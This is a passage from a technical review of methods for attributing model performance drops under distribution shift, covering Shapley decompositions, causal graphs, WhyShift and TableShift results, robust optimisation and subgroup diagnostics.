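The amount of data is a bigger concern. To imitate a real deployment, Zhang and colleagues limited themselves to 250 records from the South, though an appendix describes using half of the 7,836 southern records for evaluation and for the Shapley values. In a separate simulation with one input and one outcome, the exact attributions were −0.064 for P(X) and 0.169 for P(Y | X). With tree-based classifiers and 5,000 cases, the second attribution had a mean squared error of 0.030, which corresponds to a typical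 error of 0.17, as large as the attribution. At 50,000 cases the typical error was about 0.04. The simulated outcome shift was severe and squared error has no upper limit, so the intensive-care estimates may be steadier. But they involve six pieces instead of two, and I would want wide intervals on them.

 

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images from five hospitals for detecting tumour tissue. They assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists label what they see, and trained a linear model on fixed image features at each hospital. When they tested each model on the other four hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the change in P(X). This fits earlier findings that training methods using unlabelled images help on this dataset. However, hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the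 requirement that everything in the target also occurs in the source may hold only approximately.

### Wrong and missing arrows

In a hypothetical pair of hospitals, 20% of patients at the first and 60% at the second are old. At both, 70% of old patients and 20% of young ones have an abnormal blood test. A model's error rate is 30% for patients with an abnormal test and 10% for the rest, whatever their age. From the first hospital to the second, the share of patients with an abnormal test rises from 30% to 50%, and the model's overall error rate rises from 16% to 20%.

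If the graph has an arrow from age to the blood test, only the age distribution has changed, and the decomposition attributes the whole 0.04 to it. Without that arrow, the decomposition treats the marginal distributions of age and test results as separate factors. Changing age alone then has no effect on the tests or the error, so the whole 0.04 is attributed to the test results. The hospital would then inspect its laboratory, although the cause was older patients.

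Reversing the arrow, so that it runs from the blood test to age, gives the same wrong answer as omitting it but is harder to detect. Omitting the arrow conflicts with the data because age and test results are correlated within each hospital, while the reversed arrow fits the data from both hospitals perfectly. The reversed arrow requires two parts of the model to change between hospitals instead of one, which is a reason to suspect it but doesn't prove it wrong.

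Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of a wrong causal graph. When only P(Y | X) had changed, their method attributed none of the change in loss to P(X) with the correct graph, but split the change between P(Y) and P(X | Y) with the reversed graph. In another test, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour usually indicated the label, and a network trained in the ordinary way came to rely on colour. Its performance dropped when they changed how often colour and label agreed. With the correct graph, the method attributed the whole drop to the distribution of colour given the label. When the candidate causes were marginal distributions instead, it attributed none of the drop to colour, because half of the digits had each colour both before and after the change.

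These are crude mistakes, and the tests don't show what happens when one arrow is wrong in a graph like the one for intensive care. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, which uses simulated sales data. The graph-based method identified the right causes when the graph was correct, but failed when they misdrew the graph or left out arrows. With about 30 observations, it was unreliable even with the correct graph.

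### Attributing a change in the data instead of the loss

Zhang and colleagues built on work by Budhathoki and colleagues, who explain why a distribution changed without involving a predictive model. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as new data become less probable under the old distribution. For the joint distribution of all variables, the divergence splits exactly into one term per piece of the causal graph, so they don't need to average over orders. They use Shapley values to explain a change in one variable alone, such as a change in its mean, because the exact split no longer applies.

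This example shows how much the two kinds of attribution can differ. Suppose X has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in the source, Y equals X plus noise of variance 0.25, and a model predicts 0.9X. In the target, the mean of X falls to 0.5, and Y becomes 0.5X plus the same noise.

| | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Squared error, X changes first | −0.008 | 0.113 |
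| Squared error, Y given X changes first | −0.120 | 0.225 |
| Squared error, Shapley value | −0.064 | 0.169 |

Both changes add to the divergence, which would be the same for any model. The change in X reduced the loss, however, because the inputs moved towards zero, where a wrong slope causes less error. The outcome term is twice as large in one order as in the other, which the Shapley value of 0.169 does not show.

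Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes another measure of the change in the data. Pool equal numbers of source and target cases, and let Z record which population each came from. Information theory gives the exact identity

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right is how much X reveals about a case's origin, and the second is how much Y adds once X is known. Oda estimates the second term by training two classifiers to predict Z, one from X alone and one from both X and Y. The estimate is the X-only classifier's log loss on held-out cases minus the other classifier's.

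For the lender's borrowers, the covariate part is 0.051 and the outcome part is 0.005, on a scale whose maximum is ln 2 (0.693). Covariate shift makes up about nine tenths of the difference between the two regions but accounts for only 38% to 56% of the rise in errors. These shares differ because modest changes in default rates make it only slightly easier to guess which region a borrower came from, but add many errors for this particular model.

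Oda's measure suits questions that don't involve a particular model, such as whether annotators have started to label cases differently. In one test, Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused forest types in a region with 22% of the cases. The measure clearly detected the swap, which any monitor of the inputs would have missed. On 202 pairs of datasets with known kinds of shift, it separated outcome shift from covariate shift perfectly. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did too, but that estimate failed with 64 or more input dimensions.

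The exact split has no interaction term because it always averages over the pooled mix, but averaging over that mix is itself a choice. The identity also holds with X and Y exchanged, so the analyst still has to choose a factorization. The split counts outcome changes outside the overlap as zero. Its two parts also can't add up to more than ln 2, so a large covariate shift limits how large the outcome part can be. Oda advises against concluding from a small outcome part that the outcomes have not changed.

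### Estimating populations that nobody observed

To estimate the average loss in a population that nobody observed, one can reweight source cases, as Zhang and colleagues do, or fit a regression to the source and average its predictions over the target's X. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine the two. With g(x) for the regression's prediction, a(x) for the weight and L for the loss, the estimate for two pieces is

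E₁[g(X)] + E₀[a(X)(L − g(X))]

The second term uses the weights to correct the regression's errors. Suppose the lender's regression wrongly predicts an error rate of 0.10 for everybody, so the first term is 0.10. Salaried borrowers add nothing to the correction, and self-employed borrowers add 0.2 × 2.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10, so the estimate is 0.20, which is correct. If the regression is right but all the weights are wrongly set to 1, the first term is 0.20 and the correction is zero, so the estimate is still correct. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.14.

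Quintas-Martinez and colleagues extend this to any number of pieces, each of which needs only its regression or its weights to be correct. In simulations, the combined estimator did about as well as the better of the two simple estimators when either the regression or the weights were misspecified, but it lost its guarantee when both were. They also prove that its errors are approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals for the Shapley values.

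Interpreting the split causally requires an ordering in which causes come before effects, but not the full causal graph. It also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor differs between the two samples and affects both the explanatory variables and the outcome. Better estimation cannot establish the ordering or verify this assumption.

Two studies of the pay gap between men and women used the same causal graph but attributed the gap to different factors. The graph has arrows from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. Budhathoki and colleagues used 30,718 census records from 1994 to compare the shares of men and women earning over $50,000. They attributed almost all of the difference to occupation given education. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used 2015 data on 32,519 workers, in which women earned $7.91 an hour less than men. They found that education narrowed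 the gap and occupation given education widened it by slightly more, and they attributed most of the gap to wages given both. Both studies also used the Shapley formula, so neither the formula nor the graph can explain the disagreement, but they differ in year, sample, measure of income and estimator.

### A fixed sequence of tests for credit models

Banks need a procedure that different staff will apply in the same way, and Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, fixes the order in advance. The KS statistic measures how well a credit score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. It is the largest gap, over all possible thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that score below the threshold. When it falls by more than a set percentage, 20% in Wang's examples, the bank goes through four steps:

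1. Resample the data to check that the fall is larger than chance would produce.
2. Remove products that exist in only one period, and reweight the rest to the current mix.
3. Reweight the old borrowers with a domain classifier to match the current covariates.
4. Treat any remaining breach as a sign that the model has deteriorated, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

The bank stops as soon as the remaining fall in KS is within the limit. In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers gave a KS of 20.7%, so covariate shift explained the fall. In another, the covariates did not change but the score became less informative, and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, so covariate shift did not explain the fall and the analysis went on to the last step.

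In the second simulation, the domain classifier had an AUROC of 0.644, which is the probability that it ranks a random current case above a random old one. The covariate distributions were identical, so this suggests that the classifier had found chance patterns, although Wang calls the value close to the uninformative baseline of 0.5. The weights did little harm here, but they could do more harm in a small portfolio.

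Each of these simulations has a single cause, so neither tests what happens to an interaction. Because the covariates change first, the interaction is included in the last step and attributed to the model. For the lender, the residual would be 0.10 instead of 0.07. The residual also includes the effect of omitted variables, such as the age of a business, and that effect is weak evidence about whether the model is wrong.

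The stopping rule can also hide a real deterioration. Suppose KS falls from 50% to 36%, a relative drop of 28%, and reweighting the old borrowers gives 44%. The remaining drop from 44% to 36% is 18% in relative terms, which is within the limit, so the bank attributes the breach largely to covariate shift, even though covariate shift accounts for 6 of the 14 points lost and the residual for 8.

### When a fixed order can be defended

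Zhou and colleagues argue that when the causal order is known, Shapley values average over impossible orders, so if price affects sales, Zhou and colleagues change the price before the number of units sold. Suppose a shop cuts its price from 10 to 8 and sells 150 units instead of 100, so revenue rises by 200. Changing the price first attributes −200 to the price and +400 to the units. The reverse order gives −300 and +500, and Shapley values average the two, giving −250 and +450. Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum, who helped introduce the Shapley approach in 2021, are among those making this criticism.

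Their argument is persuasive when the first change causes the second, as when a price cut brings in customers. It is weaker when the pieces change for separate reasons, as the graph-based methods assume they do. Knowing that a patient's age comes before the patient's test results in the causal order does not establish that the hospital's age mix changed before its treatment did.

The dates of the changes are better evidence. If default rates rose everywhere a year before the lender entered the new region, the lender would have seen an error rate of 0.21 in the old region during that year. The lender would then have measured the outcome term of 0.07 directly, and the remaining 0.09 would have come with the new borrowers.

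There is a practical reason to change X first, even without dates. The error rate of 0.20 requires no labels from the new region, so the lender could use it as a forecast on opening day. The outcome term of 0.10 is how much that forecast would underestimate the actual error rate. This order suits an analyst who wants to know how far to trust such forecasts.

When there are no dates or forecast to check and neither change caused the other, the order is a convention. The analyst can then report the range across orders as well as the average. For the lender, the outcome term ranges from 0.07 to 0.10, which shows that both kinds of shift matter but not which matters more. Finding the range takes little extra work, because calculating exact Shapley values already requires the loss for every set of pieces, and subtracting those losses gives each piece's largest and smallest contributions.

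## About 170 source and target pairs in tabular data: which kind of shift dominates

Most of the decompositions so far concern one source and one target, and in several of them the researchers created the shift themselves. They show that either kind of shift can cause a large drop in performance, but not which kind usually does. To find out, Liu and colleagues applied DISDE, the three-term decomposition from Cai and colleagues, to a large collection of natural shifts in tabular data. Hongseok Namkoong is an author of both studies.

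### The WhyShift testbed

The first version of the collection, WhyShift, came out in 2023 with five datasets, 22 training methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. The August 2025 revision by Wang and colleagues has eight datasets, 172 pairs of source and target, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Like the first version, it finds that outcome-conditional shift is the most common kind. Its abstract gives no percentage, so the percentages below are from 2023.

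Three of the original datasets come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, or has recently moved house. The fourth dataset is used to predict whether a taxi ride will take more than thirty minutes, and the fifth whether a road accident will cause a long delay.

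Liu and colleagues organise the data into settings, each with one source and several targets. In one setting, the source is 195,665 people in California and the targets are the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. *WhyShift*, the documentation of the accompanying software, lists 22 settings. Eighteen apply a model to different places, two apply it to later periods, and two artificially change the age mix. The twenty natural settings, which cover place and time, contain 664 pairs of source and target. The public software last changed in November 2023, according to the code index Ecosyste.ms, so it predates the enlarged version.

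The model being diagnosed is always XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. For each pair, Liu and colleagues train it on the source with many hyperparameter settings, such as tree depth, and keep the best version. They then measure its accuracy on the source and target and use DISDE to decompose the difference.

### How much of each drop comes from changed outcomes

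Liu and colleagues present seven pairs in detail. The drop and the outcome share in the table come from their paper, and the last two columns convert the share into points of accuracy.

| Task | Source and target | Drop | Outcome share | Outcome term | Covariate terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
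| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row artificially, drawing 80% of the source but only 20% of the target from people aged 25 or under. Selecting people by age does not change the relation between covariates and income, so outcome-conditional shift should account for 0% of the performance drop, which matches the DISDE estimate.

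The other six pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of outcome-conditional shifts, so the rows are not typical cases. The shares can also mislead when the drops differ in size. Most of the loss on accidents in Oregon comes from outcome-conditional shift, but the covariate terms still account for 8.6 points, more than the whole drop between 2010 and 2017.

The main result covers many more pairs. Among pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, 87.2% had more than half of the drop attributed to outcome-conditional shift, and 70.2% had more than 60% of it. The introduction to the same paper instead says that the drop is primarily due to outcome-conditional shift in 80% of the pairs. Namkoong repeats the 80% figure in a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The paper does not define "primarily", but the figures are compatible if it means a cutoff somewhere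 between 50% and 60%.

The number of pairs is also unclear. The paper gives it as 169, both for all the possible pairs in the seven settings and for the pairs that lost more than 8 points. The six natural settings in the table contain 169 pairs: 50 for each of the three census tasks, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for later years. But they can't all have lost more than 8 points, because the pair from 2010 to 2017 lost 6.4. The percentages don't fit 169 pairs either. For 87.2%, the closest possible shares are 147 pairs (87.0%) and 148 pairs (87.6%), and no whole number of pairs gives 70.2%. Both percentages would fit a total of 47 pairs, for example, with 41 above one half and 33 above 60%, so the headline result may describe far fewer than 169 pairs.

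Outcome-conditional shift still dominates most of the large drops in the testbed, but these caveats are a reason to remember the result as "about four fifths or more" and ignore the decimal. The revision is unlikely to have changed the result much. If it kept the earlier pairs, the three new datasets brought the total from 169 to 172, and three pairs can move the overall share by at most two points.

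Liu and colleagues conjecture that omitted variables explain why outcome-conditional shift dominates, and their data offer some support. The outcome share is 100% for the taxi data, which have 7 covariates, 89% for the income data (9 covariates), 82% for the data on moving house (21), 62% for the insurance data (18) and 60% for the accident data (47). As the outcome share falls, the number of covariates rises at every step except from moving house to insurance. Five hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, but omitted variables would produce this pattern.

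The income task also makes an outcome-conditional shift nearly inevitable, because the threshold is $50,000 everywhere even though wages and prices differ. In the data, 58.9% of people in California and 89.4% of those in Puerto Rico earn less than that. The shares of white and non-white men and women differ between the two by about three points or less. A model trained only on Californians cannot learn how living in Puerto Rico affects wages, so the wage difference between people with the same recorded characteristics in the two places is counted in the outcome term.

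### A harder target or a wrong model

An outcome-conditional shift can raise the error rate while the source model remains optimal, as it did for the lender in the first section. In a simpler case, 90% of borrowers repay in the source and 60% in the target, and the lender's records don't help predict who will repay. Predicting that everyone will repay is then wrong 10% of the time in the source and 40% in the target, but it is the best prediction in both. If only 30% of the target's borrowers repaid, that prediction would be wrong 70% of the time, and predicting that nobody will repay would be wrong only 30% of the time.

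To separate these cases, Liu and colleagues use relative regret, a version of the regret that Cai and colleagues measured, expressed as a proportion of the lowest achievable loss:

relative regret = E₁[R₁(X)] / L* − 1

The numerator is the source model's average loss on the target, and L* is the lowest average loss that any model of the same type could achieve there. Relative regret is 0.40/0.40 − 1 = 0 in the lender's first case and 0.70/0.30 − 1 = 1.33, or 133%, in the second. It is zero whenever the source model is also optimal for the target, even if the target is hard to predict.

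The move from California to Puerto Rico is a clear example of a wrong model. The California model classifies 71.8% of people in Puerto Rico correctly, while predicting an income below $50,000 for everybody would be correct for 89.4%. The relative regret is therefore at least 0.282/0.106 − 1, or 166%. The 10.3-point drop in accuracy understates how badly the California model fits Puerto Rico, because Puerto Rico is an easier target: the constant prediction is more accurate there than the California model is in California.

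Liu and colleagues also computed relative regret for five older benchmarks used to test models across demographic groups. These are the Adult income data, the health survey BRFSS, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and two ACS tasks. In each, the source was the largest group by sex and race and the target was the smallest, such as white men and non-white women in Adult. Relative regret was small in all five, which suggests that a model fitted to the largest group performed nearly as well on the smallest group as the best available model.

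This result explains why a method designed to repair outcome-conditional shift might show no benefit on those benchmarks, which contain little of it. However, a model with no regret can still make many more mistakes about one group than another if the recorded covariates are less predictive for that group. The smallest group may also have too few records to train a good comparison model, which would make the estimated L* too high and the estimated regret too low.

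Relative regret does not identify the kind of shift, either. Cai and colleagues ran a census experiment with nobody over 25 in the training data. The outcome term was zero, but a model fitted to people of all ages cut the error rate on the general population from 34% to 27%, so covariate shift alone produced a relative regret of at least 26%. An analyst can use relative regret to learn whether a different model would help, but needs the decomposition to learn which distribution changed.

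### Whether accuracy on the source predicts accuracy on the target

Earlier research, mainly on images, had found that plotting many models' accuracy on the target against their accuracy on the source gives points close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. When it holds, people without target labels can pick the model that does best on the source and expect it to do best on the target too, even though every model loses accuracy.

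Liu and colleagues made such a plot for each of the seven pairs, with 22 training methods and 200 configurations of each. They fitted a straight line and computed R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.84 for the artificial age shift and 0.75 for the insurance data from 2010 to 2017, the two pairs where covariate shift dominates. For the other five pairs, it was 0.51 for taxis, 0.38 for insurance in Louisiana, 0.37 for moving house, 0.19 for income in Puerto Rico and 0.04 for accidents.

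An outcome-conditional shift can change which of two models does better on the lender's borrowers, for example a model that predicts repayment for everybody and one that predicts default for the self-employed.

| | Repayment for everybody | Default for the self-employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Target's mix with the source's default rates | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Target, with 60% of the self-employed defaulting | 0.375 | 0.275 |

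Changing only the mix of borrowers preserves the ranking, because the first model is at least as good for each kind of borrower. Once most self-employed borrowers default, the second model is better, and no one could have learned this from the source data. Covariate shift can also reverse a ranking, but only if each model is better for some kinds of case.

The evidence for a link between R² and the kind of shift is suggestive. All five pairs with mainly outcome-conditional shift have a lower R² than the two with mainly covariate shift. Within the five, however, R² does not fall as the outcome share rises. The taxi data have the highest share and the highest R², and the accident data have the lowest share and the lowest R². There are also only two pairs with mainly covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues constructed one of them.

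Their experiments on choosing among configurations are more directly useful. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, they tried three selection rules that need only source data: the highest average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, and the highest accuracy in the worst-off subgroup. All three gave similar results. Choosing the configuration that did best on held-out data from Puerto Rico gave clearly better results, both for tree ensembles and for the robust methods described next. They conclude that even a small labelled sample from the target is valuable for choosing a model, although it may be too small to train one.

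### Methods that train for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the main family of methods meant to prepare a model for a shift before it happens. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the source, whereas DRO minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions near the source, called the ambiguity set. The analyst chooses how to measure distance and how large the set should be. A common version considers every subpopulation that makes up at least some fraction of the source, such as a quarter, and minimises the loss on whichever has the highest loss.

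If the loss is the error rate, the lender still picks the model that ordinary training would have picked. The model that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong about 14% of the source's borrowers. The worst quarter contains all of these errors, so the error rate there is 0.14/0.25 = 0.56. The model that predicts default for the self-employed has a worst-quarter error rate of 0.22/0.25 = 0.88. Dividing both error rates by 0.25 does not change which is lower. In practice, training minimises a smooth loss instead of the error rate, and the two methods can then give different models. But the ambiguity set still contains only reweighted versions of the source, and the analyst has no information about whether the real target resembles any of them.

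In Liu and colleagues' tests, DRO did well on three of the seven pairs (moving house, taxis and the age shift) and poorly on the others, and its results depended heavily on the configuration. Two other families of methods, both built on XGBoost, did not clearly improve on plain XGBoost. One gives more weight to small groups or rare outcomes, and the other limits differences in predictions between groups. Tree ensembles were among the best methods on the target in six of the seven pairs, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. Their advantage on the target therefore seems to come from fitting the source better.

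Namkoong reports that, across 10,000 DRO models, the choice between trees, linear models and neural networks affected performance on the target more than the choice of ambiguity set. In a further experiment, training tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a DRO method improved their accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states but reduced it considerably across the states as a whole. That result may suit someone who cares most about the worst state, but it suggests that the worst-case distribution did not resemble most of the real targets.

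Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their November 2024 version, which covers 60,000 configurations. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and details such as the model type and how hyperparameters were selected had a larger effect than the ambiguity set or its size. Liu and colleagues had more success with changes to the data, such as adding a variable for English proficiency when the target was Puerto Rico, or collecting new labels from the kinds of people whose outcomes had changed most.

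### TableShift and changes in the label distribution

Several of these results reappear in a separate benchmark with more varied data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 tasks from medicine, education, finance, public policy and voting. In each task, one variable separates the source from the target. The table gives the accuracy lost by the better of two well-tuned tree ensembles.

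| What the model predicts | Variable that separates source and target | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.49 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.58 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.46 |
| Low rate of degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.16 |
| Death in hospital of an intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | 6.30 |
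| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient | Source of admission | 5.94 |
| High blood lead in a child | Poverty level | 5.12 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.48 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.36 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.39 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.58 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.39 |
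| Unemployment | Education level | 1.28 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including DRO and the feature-matching method DANN, and none consistently beat the well-tuned baselines. Some robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between source and target, but they were less accurate on the source, and a gap narrowed that way is of little value.

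Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues find a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. The two results are compatible. Gardner and colleagues put all 15 tasks in one plot, and a task that is easy on the source tends to be easy on the target. Each plot by Liu and colleagues covers a single task and a single source and target pair, so its R² measures whether a better model for that task stays better after the shift. Someone choosing a model for a particular task needs the evidence from these single-task plots.

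Gardner and colleagues also find that source accuracy and the change in the label distribution P(Y) together account for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Some of this is probably mechanical, because a model that predicts the same outcome for everybody has an accuracy equal to that outcome's frequency. The accuracy of models that do only slightly better will also follow that frequency closely. The same 15 changes in P(Y) also apply to all 19 methods, so the fit depends on far fewer independent observations than the plot has points.

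P(Y) can change because the mix of cases changed or because outcomes changed for the same kind of case, and the lender's overall default rate rose for both reasons. The 99% therefore does not show that pure label shift explains the drops. Gardner and colleagues treat separating the kinds of shift as outside the focus of their study. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the relation between the gap and the change in P(Y), which would be surprising if pure label shift were the cause.

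A change in P(Y) does not always lower accuracy. The share of people earning less than $50,000 is 30 percentage points higher in Puerto Rico than in California, which should make prediction easier, but the California model was still less accurate there.

### How far the 2023 result generalises

Restricting the count to drops above 8 points makes sense because the outcome share is a ratio and becomes unstable when the drop is small. But it also means the 87.2% describes large drops, not shifts in general. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 moves of a model involve mainly covariate shift and 10% of them lead to a drop above 8 points, while the other 300 involve mainly outcome-conditional shift and 60% of them lead to a drop that large. Covariate shift then accounts for 70 large drops and outcome-conditional shift for 180, so outcome-conditional shift dominates 72% of the large drops but only 30% of the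 moves. These proportions are invented, but something similar may have happened in WhyShift, where the temporal pair in the table has mainly covariate shift and falls below the cutoff.

Large drops may also be uncommon outside the testbed. Only four of the 15 TableShift tasks lost more than 8 points, even though Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Their three tasks split by region lost between 1.25 and 2.58 points, and one of them is income prediction. Its source pools several regions and its target is not as different as Puerto Rico, whereas the source in WhyShift is a single state.

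The pairs are not independent evidence. Of the 169 in the six natural settings, 150 come from three questions in one American survey, and the 50 pairs for each question share a source state. If something unusual about California's labour market makes its income model transfer badly, it will affect all 50 income comparisons. The evidence about tabular data in general is therefore closer to a handful of cases than to 169. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only economics and transport, and suggest medicine as a next step.

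The results also depend on using XGBoost as the only baseline model. XGBoost fits tabular data well. A weaker model that fit rare types of cases poorly would lose more performance when those cases became common, so its covariate terms would probably be larger.

The choice of decomposition matters most for pairs near the 50% line. The outcome-conditional share is above 50% in 87.2% of the large drops and above 60% in 70.2%, so 17% of the large drops have a share between 50% and 60%. A different convention could move many of these pairs below 50%, just as the lender's outcome share was above or below one half depending on the order of the changes. The 70.2% figure is therefore safer to rely on. DISDE may also understate the role of outcome-conditional shift, because it counts all losses on cases outside the overlap as covariate shift.

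The result also varies by dataset. For accident models, *WhyShift* reports that covariate shift dominates in 5 of 7 pairs from Florida, 8 of 11 from Minnesota, and 22 of 31 from California. The California count must contain an error or follow a different rule, because that setting has only 13 targets. Even so, the California to Oregon pair, with an outcome share of 60%, appears to be an exception within its setting.

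There is even less evidence on shifts over time. The two temporal settings start from 2010 insurance data for New York and for California, and *WhyShift* reports covariate shift as dominant in both pairs it counts for each setting. This is somewhat surprising, since the Affordable Care Act extended public insurance to many low-income adults in 2014, which should have changed who is insured at a given income. Four pairs from one survey question are too few to show what usually happens over time. A bank or hospital that applies last year's model to this year's cases faces a shift over time, but the large shares attributed to outcome-conditional shift in *WhyShift* come almost entirely from moving models between places.

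## Income and hospital readmission models: locating the people and variables behind the drop

The outcome shares that Liu and colleagues report are averages over everyone in the overlap. They can show that changed outcomes caused most of a drop, but not whose outcomes changed or which covariates are involved. An average can even hide the change altogether. For example, salaried borrowers might default more often in the lender's new region than in the old one while self-employed borrowers default less often, and the two changes could cancel out.

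| | Target share | Source error rate | Target error rate | Contribution to the outcome term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salaried | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.075 |
| Self-employed | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the target's mix of borrowers, the outcome term is zero, so the covariate term accounts for the whole rise in error from 0.14 to 0.20. The lender would conclude that each kind of borrower behaves as before, even though the error rate for salaried borrowers has risen from 10% to 25%. The outcome term depends on the mix, and is 0.055 on the shared distribution, which has more salaried borrowers.

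A large drop in accuracy for a small group can also barely change the average, even when no gains elsewhere offset it. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, outcomes changed for only 7.8% of cases and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point, so accuracy within that group must have fallen by about six points.

### Income prediction: finding where outcomes differ

Liu and colleagues looked for the people behind the income model's drop from California to Puerto Rico. They had 20,000 labelled records from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. Their algorithm has four steps:

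1. Train a domain classifier to separate the two places, and use its probabilities to reweight both samples to the shared distribution, the artificial mix of people who are common in both.
2. Fit one predictor of income to the weighted Californian records and another to the weighted Puerto Rican records.
3. For each person, take the absolute difference between the two predictions.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to these differences, and keep the branches where the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

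If the lender's two predictors output default probabilities, they differ by 0.15 for both salaried and self-employed borrowers. Taking absolute values keeps the two differences from cancelling, so a threshold of 0.10 picks out both groups. If the predictors output only "repay" or "default", they would give the same output for every borrower, because most borrowers in each group repay in both regions.

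None of these steps uses the model that performs badly, so the algorithm also picks out the self-employed borrowers, even though the lender's model has become more accurate for them. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to work that describes how distributions differ but does not measure how much the difference affects performance.

With XGBoost as the predictor, the tree selected women aged 31 or over with at least a college education who work between 34.5 and 49.5 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. With neural networks, it selected women aged 39 or over with a college education who work more than 35.5 hours, whatever their occupation. Liu and colleagues describe the region more broadly, as college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. The two trees selected similar groups, which suggests that the result is not specific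 to XGBoost, although both trees are based on the same records.

They then simulated targeted data collection. They trained five kinds of model (logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost) on the Californian data alone, and then with 250 Puerto Rican records added, chosen either at random or from the region. The records from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones. One likely reason is that 250 records of similar people can outweigh the Californians who resemble them, while random records are spread too thinly among the 20,000 to change a model much anywhere.

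Liu and colleagues call the study a "(heuristic) vignette" and not a rigorous analysis. The algorithm doesn't check whether a region reflects more than noise in the two predictors, and a tree that searches for large differences will tend to find some by chance. The reduction in labels is also hypothetical, because the algorithm needed labelled Puerto Rican records to find the region. An analyst who already has 4,000 such records could train on all of them. The method would save money if a small labelled sample were enough to find the region and the analyst then had to decide where to collect more, but the experiment didn't test this.

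### From two terms to a ranking of variables

A rule such as "women over 31 with a college education" describes who is affected, but sex, age and education need not be the reason. Feng and colleagues try to measure how much each variable contributes to the loss, for covariate shift and outcome-conditional shift separately. They divide the covariates into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and conditional covariates Z, such as diagnoses. The joint distribution then has three pieces:

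P(W) P(Z | W) P(Y | W, Z)

We can split the drop into a baseline term, a conditional-covariate term and an outcome term by replacing three source distributions with the target's, one after the other: the distribution of W, that of Z given W, and that of the outcome given both. In the example of the two hypothetical hospitals whose patients differed in age, W is age and Z is the blood test. Old patients make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 60% of the second's. Suppose the share of old patients with an abnormal test also rises from 70% to 80%, and the model's error rate for patients with an abnormal test rises from 30% to 40%.

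| Pieces taken from the second hospital | Error rate | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.160 | |
| Age | 0.200 | Baseline: 0.040 |
| Age, and test results given age | 0.212 | Conditional covariate: 0.012 |
| All three | 0.268 | Outcome: 0.056 |

Feng and colleagues then divide the conditional-covariate and outcome terms among the variables in Z using partial shifts, hypothetical changes that involve only a subset s of those variables. In a partial covariate shift, the variables in s take their target distribution given W, and the remaining variables keep their source relation to those in s. This amounts to guessing that the variables in s come earlier in the causal order. Feng and colleagues give family history as a reasonable example because it precedes other diagnoses, whereas treatments usually follow from them.

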